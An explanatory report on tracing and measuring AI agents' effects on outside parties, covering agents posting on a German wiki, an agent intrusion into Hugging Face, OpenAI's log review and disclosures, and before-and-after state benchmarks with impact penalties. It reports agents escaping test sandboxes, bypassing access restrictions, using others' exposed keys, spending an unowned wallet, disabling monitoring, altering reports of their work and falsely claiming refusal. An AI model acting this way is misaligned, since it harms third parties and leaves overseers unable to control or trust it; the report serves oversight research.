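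The edits stopped the day after the visits began. Agents had posted on 26 of the previous 30 days, so coincidence is possible but not very likely. The test might also have been due to end that day, with the employees looking at the wiki as part of a review. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) later examined the public records of urlquery, a service that scans web links for security threats. Agents had been sending it thousands of requests since mid-April, many aimed at the same data sources as the DseWiki agents, and that traffic collapsed on the same day. The cause therefore lay with whoever ran the agents, not with the moderator's actions, though the test could still have ended on schedule.

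Together, these traces make a hoax very unlikely. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that a large OpenAI customer ran the agents. Such a customer could have produced the names, the Azure addresses and the page requests, and if OpenAI had noticed and suspended the account, that would also explain the visits and the sudden stop. The researchers argued against this explanation because running so many agents for weeks would have been expensive for an outsider, the tasks did not match any public test they could find, and OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked some of what the agents tried. These arguments are reasonable, but they depend on assumptions about what customers do and how well the safeguards work.

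OpenAI at first told reporters that it was reviewing the report and had not been able to see it before publication. On 5 September it confirmed in a post on X that the agents were its own, as the researchers had inferred. The case offers a rare check on attribution by outsiders, which was possible only because OpenAI chose to answer.

Outsiders still don't know much about the cause. Von Arx and colleagues could read what the agents posted but not their chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. They also did not know whether the task was part of training or testing. Willison asks how so many agents came to use the same obscure wiki, and suggests that training may have rewarded agents that used it, so that later ones started out inclined to go there. OpenAI could probably answer this from its records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had argued a year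 earlier that developers should keep such information and give it to investigators on request, because chains of thought can help to identify why an incident happened.

### The search for more sites

Publishing the data let other people search for more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and told the agent to look for the same odd names and recurring phrases elsewhere. Within hours he was sharing sites that the report had not mentioned. A volunteer group called Swarmchasers then traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, and Von Arx and colleagues added ten sites to their report.

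Most of these finds were small. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes a wiki that a high-school teacher built for a chemistry class, where agents made close to 30 edits between May and July. On some simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Another researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, found that agents had used access keys that other people had left exposed online to get public crime statistics from the FBI. At least one of those keys ended up in a log that anyone could read.

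Searching by names and phrases works well for finding agents that write like known ones, but it will miss agents that posted under ordinary names or only changed a number in a table. It can also produce false matches, and since 4 September anyone has been able to copy the agents' style for fun. A wiki's edit history can help rule out some copycats, because a post dated before the report appeared cannot be an imitation of it. Axios notes that much of what the volunteers found lacked independent confirmation and that they had not traced most of the new sites to any company. For those sites, nobody has a log of visits from OpenAI's network or an admission.

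Cable and colleagues dealt with this problem by grading their evidence. They are more confident that agents were active on urlquery from 6 March, two months before the wiki posts, than that agents were behind some bursts of requests from November 2025. They also found three attempts to break into public data providers, including an Australian government health site. All three arose during ordinary data look-ups, and they saw no sign that any succeeded. They linked two of the attempts to the DseWiki agents through shared targets, tactics and timing, but did not claim this link for the third, on the University of New Mexico's digital library.

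The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, searched its own records and found edits that it believes OpenAI's agents made (*OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects*, 2026). Almost all were test edits in sandboxes, the areas wikis set aside for practice, and none were on pages that general readers see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently to fetch data from other sites through it. Agents also took notes in a public note-taking tool, and their heavy automated traffic may have contributed to a partial outage. The foundation found no coordination between agents and no breach of its systems.

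Unlike the DseWiki moderator, the foundation has security staff and full server logs, yet it still writes only that "we believe" OpenAI operates the agents. It also complains of the effort that attribution took, a burden on an outsider that would have been far smaller if the agents had identified themselves, as Wikipedia's rules require of bots. Mint's *OpenAI bots made millions of Wikipedia requests, may have contributed to outage* reports OpenAI's reply that it was working with the foundation to review the activity and had not verified that its agents caused the outage.

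### The dispute over disclosure

OpenAI did not mention the wiki publicly until the researchers had. SiliconANGLE quotes its explanation that it had treated misalignment, a model's failure to do what people intended, "largely as a research question". On this view, reports of such behaviour belong in a research publication or a system card, the document a company issues about a model's tests and risks. OpenAI regarded the wiki episode as similar to cases it had already described in such documents. It contrasted the episode with the Hugging Face intrusion, which it handled as a security incident and disclosed the day after. It added that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment, and promised a framework within weeks. It also said it was still notifying parties whom its models had affected in less significant ways.

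This argument has some merit, because models constantly do unexpected things during training, and a company that announced every case would make the important ones hard to find. But a system card is no substitute for notifying the people affected. Researchers can learn from it that agents sometimes write where they should not, but it would not have helped a moderator deleting pages in Germany find out whose agents were creating them or whom to ask to stop.

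Critics also doubted that the decision was only about categories. Willison quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks before and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face intrusion. Reuters also reported that attempts to investigate more widely met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI did not say in its public statement what it had known or when. The visits of 21 June suggest that some employees knew about the wiki then, but outsiders cannot tell from them how far up the company the news had travelled.

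Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, calls OpenAI's silence about the wiki a cover-up and lists the occasions when it could have mentioned the incident. OpenAI left it out of its technical report of 26 August on the Hugging Face intrusion and its reply of 31 August to members of Congress, although Mowshowitz reads one of their questions as clearly asking about such cases. The outside reviewers of the intrusion could not supply the missing information because, as Redwood Research explains, earlier incidents from training were outside their scope. OpenAI's explanation accounts least well for the omission from the reply to Congress, since a company can think an episode too minor to announce and still mention it when asked.

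Von Arx went further and said that the Hugging Face intrusion would probably not have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki episode. The evidence for this is thin. The intrusion began only 17 days after the main wiki activity ended. OpenAI already had the information it would have disclosed, so disclosure could have prevented the intrusion only if outside pressure had changed the company's precautions within that time.

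Mowshowitz wants disclosure to be mandatory. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not have covered these events. The European Union does require reporting. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when, so outsiders can't tell whether it arrived before or after the story broke.

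It is also unclear whether European rules required a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the code of practice OpenAI signed gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category well. The tens of hours the moderator spent are a measurable harm, though unlikely to count as a serious one, so the article is not quite right to describe this as a gap for misalignment that causes "no measurable harm". If regulators apply the threshold to each site separately, a company whose agents cause small losses on many wikis might never have to report any of them. Even when a report is required, it goes to the authorities, so it does not inform the moderator.

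## OpenAI searches its logs for its agents' effects on others

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then began searching its logs for other organisations that its agents had affected. This seems to be the largest attempt so far to list agents' external effects after the fact. OpenAI has an advantage over the people who investigated DseWiki because it knows which agents are its own and has their commands and chains of thought.

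### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and were not supposed to have internet access. They got online anyway and looked for the test's answers in other companies' systems. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI states that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. They also stored files in a user's account on another, unnamed service, and took control of an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes an emergency for Hugging Face's security team but no major damage to its systems or customers.

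On 19 July, agents that had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters during a separate test run. This effect was unintended but not external, because OpenAI was the operator.

Most of the dates below come from the technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published the same day.

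| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents getting online without permission |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to the cybersecurity test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' heavy activity brings down an internal service; responders find that it has been compromised |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests |
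| 11–13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face's systems until Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its own data |
| 19 July | Another security alert starts an investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

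OpenAI took only a day after the alert of 19 July to connect its agents to the break-in, so most of the delay came before the alert. Hugging Face did not learn whose agents had attacked it until nine days after the break-in began, and about eight weeks after an OpenAI team had first seen agents getting online without permission.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But the responders on 27 June had already found the board and linked it to the test, which continued. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

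Agents doing unrelated work had also affected Hugging Face before the July intrusion. On 26 May, they created a repository there using access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed online. OpenAI has found no evidence that the two incidents are connected, so an inventory would need to list them separately.

### How the review works

The review covers about 50 petabytes of records. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that AI systems pick out possible cases and human investigators then examine the evidence. The search uses roughly 7,000 Nvidia chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. That is about $3 per chip per hour, so the figure probably covers computing but not the investigators' time. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI expects the review to take months.

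The investigators see only what the AI systems pass on to them. Suppose the records contain 1,000 real cases and the systems catch 900. No person sees the other 100, and the investigators cannot tell from the results how many were missed. They could estimate the number by reading a random sample of the rejected records, but the sample would have to be very large. If the 100 missed cases were among a billion rejected records, a sample of ten million would contain one on average.

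The filter may also find familiar behaviour more reliably than new behaviour. When OpenAI re-examined its training runs for the August report, it tuned its monitor to catch the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the Hugging Face incident, and it may tune the wider review's filter in the same way.

According to TechSpot, the activities found so far include bypassing access restrictions, using credentials that other people had exposed, injecting commands into websites and turning public pages into message boards. These categories describe what the agents did, which is what OpenAI's logs record, rather than how it affected others. Using someone's exposed key to look up one public figure would fall into the same category as using it to copy a company's private files.

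An entry therefore needs a separate measure of severity. In a 28 July update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) distinguished compromising a whole platform, as happened at Hugging Face, from accessing single accounts on other services. It separately mentioned that agents had used public tools, such as screenshot services, without compromising any platform or account.

OpenAI's published reports on individual cases can now also include a rating. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company marked two of the four cases it released in October as "critical". In one of the critical cases, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had blocked its first request. Hospital-bed statistics are not obviously sensitive, so the rating may reflect how far the agent went to get them more than any damage to the website.

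The hospital-bed case also helps explain why such effects stayed hidden. An automated grader marked some of the agent's research responses as correct, so the scores did not consistently reveal a problem. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all its evaluations and reinforcement learning, the part of training in which models learn by trial and reward.

### From four accounts to more than 100 organisations

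OpenAI's figures have grown since July, but they count different things.

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | 1 | Organisations that OpenAI named as affected |
| 28 July | 4, plus "a few" | Accounts on other services that agents had accessed |
| 16 September | 6 | Published reports under a new disclosure framework |
| 26 September | More than 100 | Organisations that OpenAI had notified |
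| 16 October | 19 | Cases on OpenAI's disclosure page |
| 16 November | More than 80 | Losses of control during testing that OpenAI had reported to California's attorney general |

The number of organisations notified comes closest to a count of external effects. The 19 published cases all involve misalignment, but not all of them affected outsiders. Two of the first six reports, described in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, concerned models that altered summaries of their own work. One case can also affect several organisations, and several cases can affect the same one. Readers therefore cannot work out how much OpenAI has left unpublished by comparing the 19 cases with the 100 notifications.

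The figure of more than 80 losses of control comes from a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI had reported these incidents itself, and they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

A notification does not prove damage either, because OpenAI also alerts organisations when it cannot tell whether they meant the information to be public. Suppose an agent downloads a spreadsheet from a web address with no password. The owner may have published it deliberately or forgotten it was there, and OpenAI's logs would look the same in both cases.

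Some of the notifications seem to concern real intrusions. Inc. Russia reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI told dozens of organisations that its agents had got into their systems, in some cases with access to employees' personal data. Most of these episodes had not been public before. If this allegation is accurate, a sizeable share of the notifications were more than precautionary.

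The four accounts were those connected with the Hugging Face intrusion, while the figure of more than 100 organisations comes from a much broader search and includes doubtful cases. The increase therefore does not mean that the harm grew 25-fold. Hugging Face was still the most severe case OpenAI had found when it published the later figure.

Forlini reports that most of the 19 published cases occurred in May or June. Agents may have misbehaved more in those months, or OpenAI may have searched those months' records first. The date of the earliest case is also uncertain, because Forlini puts the first of the 19 in January 2026, while The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* dates the earliest of the first six to October 2025.

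### The Medicare portal and a cryptocurrency wallet

Two cases show what an entry can contain and how long it can take to reach the people affected. In June, an agent researching public spending on medicines got past the restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The authorities did not hear of it until September. TechSpot gives only the months, so the delay was between 63 days (30 June to 1 September) and 121 days (1 June to 30 September).

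The length of the delay matters because the portal's operator needs its own records to check what the agent did. If the operator kept access logs for 90 days, for example, a notice after 63 days would have left almost four weeks to examine them, while a notice after 121 days would have come a month too late.

The known effect was access to data, so there is nothing to restore. The size of the effect depends on what the agents read and where, and accounts differ. TechSpot reports that the confirmed unauthorised access was limited to the one portal, and that the agents' visits to several other Australian government sites involved public information. California's complaint, as summarised by IBTimes UK, alleges access to non-public data from Australian government "websites". The plural may be loose wording, or California may consider some of the information that TechSpot describes as public to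 be private.

This may be the attempt on an Australian government health site that Cable and colleagues found in public records. If so, OpenAI used its logs to determine whether the attempt had succeeded, which outsiders could not do.

In the second case, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family spent cryptocurrency during testing on 26 June from a wallet that its testers had not given it. Forlini reports that OpenAI discovered this in September, between 67 and 96 days later. OpenAI published the case in mid-October, about 110 days after the payment. The owner may not have lost much, because the means of using the wallet were public and OpenAI calls it a test wallet in the title of its report.

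The evidence about the cause is unusually good because it includes the model's reasoning from before the payment, whereas the PocketOS agent wrote its "confession" afterward. In its chain of thought, the model questioned whether it had permission and reasoned that anyone could steal the funds at any time. This reasoning may not fully explain the payment, but it makes it unlikely that the model mistook the wallet for its own.

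The model's reasoning also raises the question of which baseline to measure the owner's loss against. The owner lost the whole payment compared with a wallet that nobody touched, but almost nothing if a thief would soon have emptied it anyway. The untouched wallet is the better baseline for an inventory, because the other would let an operator write off damage to anything its owner had failed to protect.

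### What outsiders found first

Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before OpenAI knew of it, and outside researchers made the DseWiki posts public. Satter and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that six groups of independent investigators made the later discoveries on other websites, and described the agents' behaviour there as closer to spam than to hacking. The Business Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a software package repository.

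Not all of these cases count against the search. Some people at OpenAI already knew about DseWiki, so the failure in that case was not disclosing it. Judging the search would require knowing how many of the outsiders' discoveries were already on OpenAI's private list.

Ecologists use a similar comparison, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many animals live in an area. Suppose OpenAI's list has 100 organisations, outsiders independently find 20, and 10 of those 20 are on OpenAI's list. The list would then contain about half of the affected organisations, so the total would be about 200. The estimate assumes each search is equally likely to find any given case, which is doubtful here. Outsiders mostly find posts on public pages, while OpenAI's logs can also reveal an agent that only read something. Even a rough estimate would require OpenAI to disclose which organisations it has notified,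 or to let someone else compare the lists.

OpenAI may have only partial records of other incidents. In August, OpenAI disclosed that two external testing partners had identified cases in which its models exceeded the intended limits of a test and reached the public internet. The partners were running those tests, so they were the operators and OpenAI was the vendor. A search of OpenAI's own test records might have missed these cases.

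The logs may also have gaps. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The agents under investigation may have been able to affect the records the review depends on, though disabling a monitor is different from deleting a log.

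### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to examine in detail how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident. Redwood Research counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

OpenAI set the limits of the review. According to METR (2026), it covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents from training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation process and its planned remedies. This period began a month after the first sighting in May and four days after the main burst of edits on DseWiki had ended. It ended six days before the alert that led OpenAI to connect its agents with Hugging Face.

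METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 worth. The review's limits matter more than this free use for judging the inventory. The reviewers published their findings a month before OpenAI reported notifying more than 100 organisations, and they could not examine how OpenAI was investigating. Their report therefore supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did in July but does not verify the wider search.

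In November, OpenAI promised deeper access to four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments, which include testing whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch this. The assignments do not include checking the list of affected organisations. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold some material to protect security or intellectual property.

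### Voluntary disclosure and the case for a legal duty

Since September, OpenAI has published individual cases under a voluntary procedure announced in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to investigate, and ITPro notes that technical staff decide whether to publish it. A published report covers what happened, any harm and how the problem was discovered. It need not name the party affected. Forlini, for example, could not establish which government's website had lost the hospital-bed data.

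Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it needs little further investigation, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases have no fixed deadline. These are the most likely to concern outsiders, since they include cases that may require notifying third parties. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would have handled the Hugging Face intrusion as a complex case.

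OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri defended the company's record to the Associated Press, saying that since July it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created the disclosure framework. He also said that California's lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

The complaint about being singled out has some merit. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That figure is based on what OpenAI told Bonta's office, and a company that had never searched its logs would have had less to hand over. If regulators judge companies by how many incidents they report, they will discourage companies from looking for them. This is a reason to require every developer to do the same search and reporting.

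The other main argument for mandatory reporting is that OpenAI alone currently decides which records to search for its inventory, which cases to publish and how long a complex investigation may take. The lawsuit alleges that the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company has not been transparent. The review has made more information public since July, but outsiders still cannot verify its totals.

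A duty to report would not by itself have made these discoveries much faster. According to The Next Web, the five-day and fifteen-day deadlines in the European code of practice begin only when the company becomes aware of the event. In the wallet case, OpenAI did not know about the payment for at least 67 days, so even a strict deadline of this kind would not have started during that time. Shortening that period would take a different rule, such as one requiring companies to monitor their agents continuously or search their logs at fixed intervals.

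According to IBTimes UK, the two claims in California's lawsuit concern misleading statements about safety and testing that endangered the public, not late notification. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, less than the cost of half a day's computing for the log review. A court might count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

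## Tests that compare a system before and after an agent's run

In its review, OpenAI starts from records of what its agents did and tries to work out whom they affected. A tester can instead start from what changed, because they control the whole system and can copy it before the agent starts and again when it stops. Comparing the copies gives a state difference, a list of everything that differs between them, including changes nobody thought to look for.

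### How the checks work

Most apps keep their data in tables, where each payment, message or calendar event has its own row with a unique key. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tests agents on replicas of four workplace services, including Slack and Google Calendar. Its program saves every table before and after a run and compares the two copies. A row is added if its key is only in the second copy, deleted if its key is only in the first, and updated if its key is in both but its content has changed.

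Each task's author writes assertions that describe the expected changes. For a repayment, an assertion might require exactly one added row in the payments table, with the friend as receiver and 20 dollars as the amount. The agent fails the task if it makes any change that no assertion describes, unless the change is to a field the author has told the program to ignore, such as a timestamp. Of the nine models that Pysklo and colleagues tried on 224 tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 passed the most (76%) and Llama 4 Scout the fewest (29%).

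AppWorld, which Harsh Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, applied the same idea to nine everyday apps modelled on services such as Amazon, Spotify and the payment app Venmo. According to *AppWorld Challenge*, a public leaderboard, the apps hold the records of about 100 simulated people, and agents can operate them through 457 API functions.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks built from scenarios, which are templates such as buying a shirt in a given colour and size. Each scenario produces several tasks and comes with a program that prepares the database, a program that solves the task to prove it can be done, and a set of tests that compare the first and last states of the database. The tests check for both expected and unexpected changes, and leave the agent free to choose how it completes the task. AppWorld reports the share of tasks in which an agent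 passes every test, and the share of scenarios in which it passes every task.

### How models have scored

The best early agent on the harder of AppWorld's two test sets used GPT-4o and completed 30.2% of the tasks and 13.0% of the scenarios. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld*, which draws on the public leaderboard's files, gives pass rates of 62% for GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and 73% for the much smaller Qwen3-14B. Several research groups train models on AppWorld's practice tasks, which may explain the smaller model's lead. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had completed 85.3% of the tasks in 34 scenarios from the harder set and 70.6% of those scenarios.

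Chen and colleagues then turned those scenarios into 516 new tasks in which the agent has to consult the user, for example about which of two shirts to return. The best agent they tested, using Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6%. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%, but it completed 78.1% when the researchers gave it the user's answers in advance, so most of its failures came from not getting the information it needed.

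These scores don't show how often agents caused side effects, because an agent can fail a task by leaving it unfinished, by changing something extra, or both. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures the two kinds of failure separately. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets, and each has a list of the changes the user has authorised. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs across 11 models. Half of the runs with unauthorised changes (7.6% of the total) had an effect visible outside the workspace.

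In the paper, 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also included an unauthorised change. But 45 of the tasks use deliberately ambiguous requests, such as to forward Alice's email when two emails fit. In these tasks, any change the agent makes before asking for clarification counts as unauthorised, while the goal counts as met by default. Without them, the figure falls to 4.1%, which is a better estimate of how often an agent meets the user's goal but also makes an unauthorised change.

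Success rates poorly predicted which models made unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4. The benchmark measures whether changes were authorised, not whether they caused harm. An agent that answers a customer's email is therefore penalised if it also adds a comment to the related internal ticket, even if the comment is helpful.

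*Task Success Is Not Enough* replays the agent's successful commands on a copy of the starting data. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) also examined commands, because its checks confirmed only that the requested result existed. On tasks that required only information, it found that one type of agent sent unrequested changes in 9 of 465 runs and another in 2 of 466. Such an audit covers the agent's requests and the platform's responses, so it can miss changes that the platform then makes by itself, such as closing every ticket linked to the one the agent closed. A full state difference would include those changes.

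### Gaps in the checks

The usefulness of a before-and-after comparison depends on the rules for judging the differences. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) repeated the last command in correct solutions to 48 AppWorld tasks from 16 templates. The repeated command added nothing to the database in 11 templates. In the other five, it added data, and AppWorld's tests rejected the result in three templates and accepted it in two.

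In one of those two templates, the agent must request money from coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests, and the altered one sends four, two of them to the same person. The tests use the receiver of each new request to find the expected share, so both duplicates match the same entry, and no test counts the requests. Abrich added a test that counts them, and it rejected every duplicate while still passing every correct run.

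Agents repeat such commands on their own. In AppWorld's published runs from 2024, agents created a payment request in 249 runs and sent an identical request twice in 29 of them. Six of those 29 runs ended with both requests in the database. All 29 failed the task, so there is no sign that the gap inflated those scores. It could matter more in training, because three published methods use AppWorld's test results as rewards, and a model that sent the duplicate but otherwise completed the task would earn the full reward.

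Abrich also tested WorkArena, a set of office tasks that agents do in a web browser. Its checker uses a script in the page to detect when an agent fills in a field that the task did not mention. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the script's record. When the checker ran only after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. Comparing the complete saved record with the expected one could catch these extra entries, but a task can have several acceptable end states, and the test would have to allow for each.

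Even a perfect check can miss damage if it covers only one run. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models repeatedly on 20 business tasks, starting each run with a fresh database, and calculated the damage by comparing the system's state before and after. In one task, the agent was supposed to wait for a review board to approve a change. Claude Opus 4.6 went ahead without approval in 5 of 32 runs, so a single test run would have missed the problem 84% of the time. In the main test, no model caused damage in every run of the same task.

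One family of models made the forbidden change while stating that it had refused to. A grader who read only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal. Comparing the system's state before and after the run revealed the change, because that comparison doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

### Six changed rows and three baselines

Suppose a user asks an agent to repay a friend, Ana, 20 dollars and record it in a note. The payment app is slow to confirm, so the agent pays again, then updates the note. Meanwhile, another friend, Ben, asks the user for 8 dollars. The app sends an alert with each payment and calculates balances from the list of payments instead of storing them. Six rows have therefore changed: two payments, two alerts, the note and Ben's request.

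The task requires two rows, one for a payment and one for the new line in the note. The alert that comes with the payment is permitted, Ben made his request himself, and the second payment and its alert are unexpected. Which of these changes the agent is responsible for depends on the baseline. Researchers have compared the system with three baselines: its starting state, the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing at all, and the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing at the latest step.

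| Changed row | Status | Starting state | No action at all | No action at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dollars to Ana | Required | Counts | Counts | Counts once |
| New line in the note | Required | Counts | Counts | Counts once |
| Alert to Ana | Permitted | Counts | Counts | Counts once |
| Ben's request for 8 dollars | Another user's | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| Second 20 dollars to Ana | Unexpected | Counts | Counts | Counts once |
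| Second alert to Ana | Unexpected | Counts | Counts | Counts once |
| **Total** | | **6** | **5** | **5** |

The starting state is the easiest baseline to record, but comparing against it counts Ben's request as an effect of the agent. The other two baselines exclude the request, provided that Ben would have sent it anyway. If he sent it because he had seen the payment to Ana in a public feed, the agent did contribute to it, but nobody can tell from the row alone whether that happened.

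Benchmarks mostly avoid this problem by giving each run its own copy of the system. Ben can't change anything in that copy, so apart from the effects of clocks and scheduled jobs, its starting state is also what would have existed had the agent done nothing. *EnvOS* (2026) deliberately changes the system during the run. For example, while an agent is booking a clinic appointment, the test changes the clinic's location after the agent has read it. The tester can separate that change from the agent's because they know exactly which record the test altered and when. The operator of a live system has no equivalent list of the changes that the agent didn't make.

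### Penalties for changing too much

The three baselines come from earlier research on reinforcement learning, which tried to train agents to avoid side effects without anyone listing them in advance. The resulting formulas are known as impact measures. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give their general form:

Total reward = task reward − β × distance between the current state and the baseline

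The weight β sets how much side effects count against the agent's reward. If β is too low, the agent ignores side effects, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing. With a well-chosen value, the agent will break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward is large, but will not break a vase to save a few steps.

A poor baseline gives the agent bad incentives. Suppose the task of repaying Ana is worth 10 points, β is 1 and the distance is the number of changed rows. If the distance is measured once, at the end, against the starting state, the run above scores 10 − 6 = 4. If the agent also deletes Ben's request, which has nothing to do with its task, one fewer row differs from the starting state and the score rises to 5.

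Comparing with no action removes that incentive but can create another, because Krakovna and colleagues apply the penalty after every step. Suppose a correct run produces one payment, one alert and one new line in the note. The agent earns 10 points when it finishes the work. If it then waits for ten steps, it loses 3 points at each, or 30 in total. If it instead deletes the line in the first step and cancels the payment in the second, only the alert remains. It then loses 2 points, 1 point, and 1 point at each of the other eight steps, or 11 in total. The agent therefore scores higher by undoing its own useful work.

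With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized once for each change, when it makes the change, and is not penalized for waiting. This removes the incentive to undo the payment, but also any credit for correcting a mistake. If the agent notices the duplicate payment and cancels it, a simple row count adds a penalty for the cancellation too.

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated these failures in gridworlds, simulated grids that an agent crosses one square at a time. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. When the starting state was the baseline, agents under most versions of the penalty took the sushi off the belt, because eating it could not be reversed. In another, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it reached the end and smashed. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, many versions of the agent collected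 the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline avoided both failures.

If an agent schedules a payment for next week, no money has moved when the step ends, so the system looks almost the same as if the agent had done nothing at that step. To catch the delayed payment, a test can simulate what would follow from each of the two states if the agent then did nothing, but this requires a good model of the system. Doing nothing can also be a poor standard. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any step leads to a crash. The agent is then not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it too.

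### Measuring distance by what remains possible

Counting rows treats a typing error in a note and the deletion of someone's only family photograph alike. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, counts lost possibilities instead. Write R(s; x) for how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and in between it shrinks with the number of steps. At a discount of 1% per step, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90. The distance between the current state s and the baseline s′ is then:

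d(s; s′) = the average, over all states x, of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Suppose a system has 100 possible states, the agent could reach all of them from the baseline, and the number of steps doesn't matter. An action that makes one state permanently unreachable has a distance of 0.01, and an action that makes 40 unreachable has a distance of 0.4. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline. It gave every irreversible action the maximum penalty of 1, so breaking one vase received the same penalty as breaking a hundred.

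Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. For each one they compare Q(s, a), the most reward the agent could still collect towards that goal after taking action a in state s, with what it could collect after doing nothing, written ∅:

Penalty = the sum, over the auxiliary goals, of |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|

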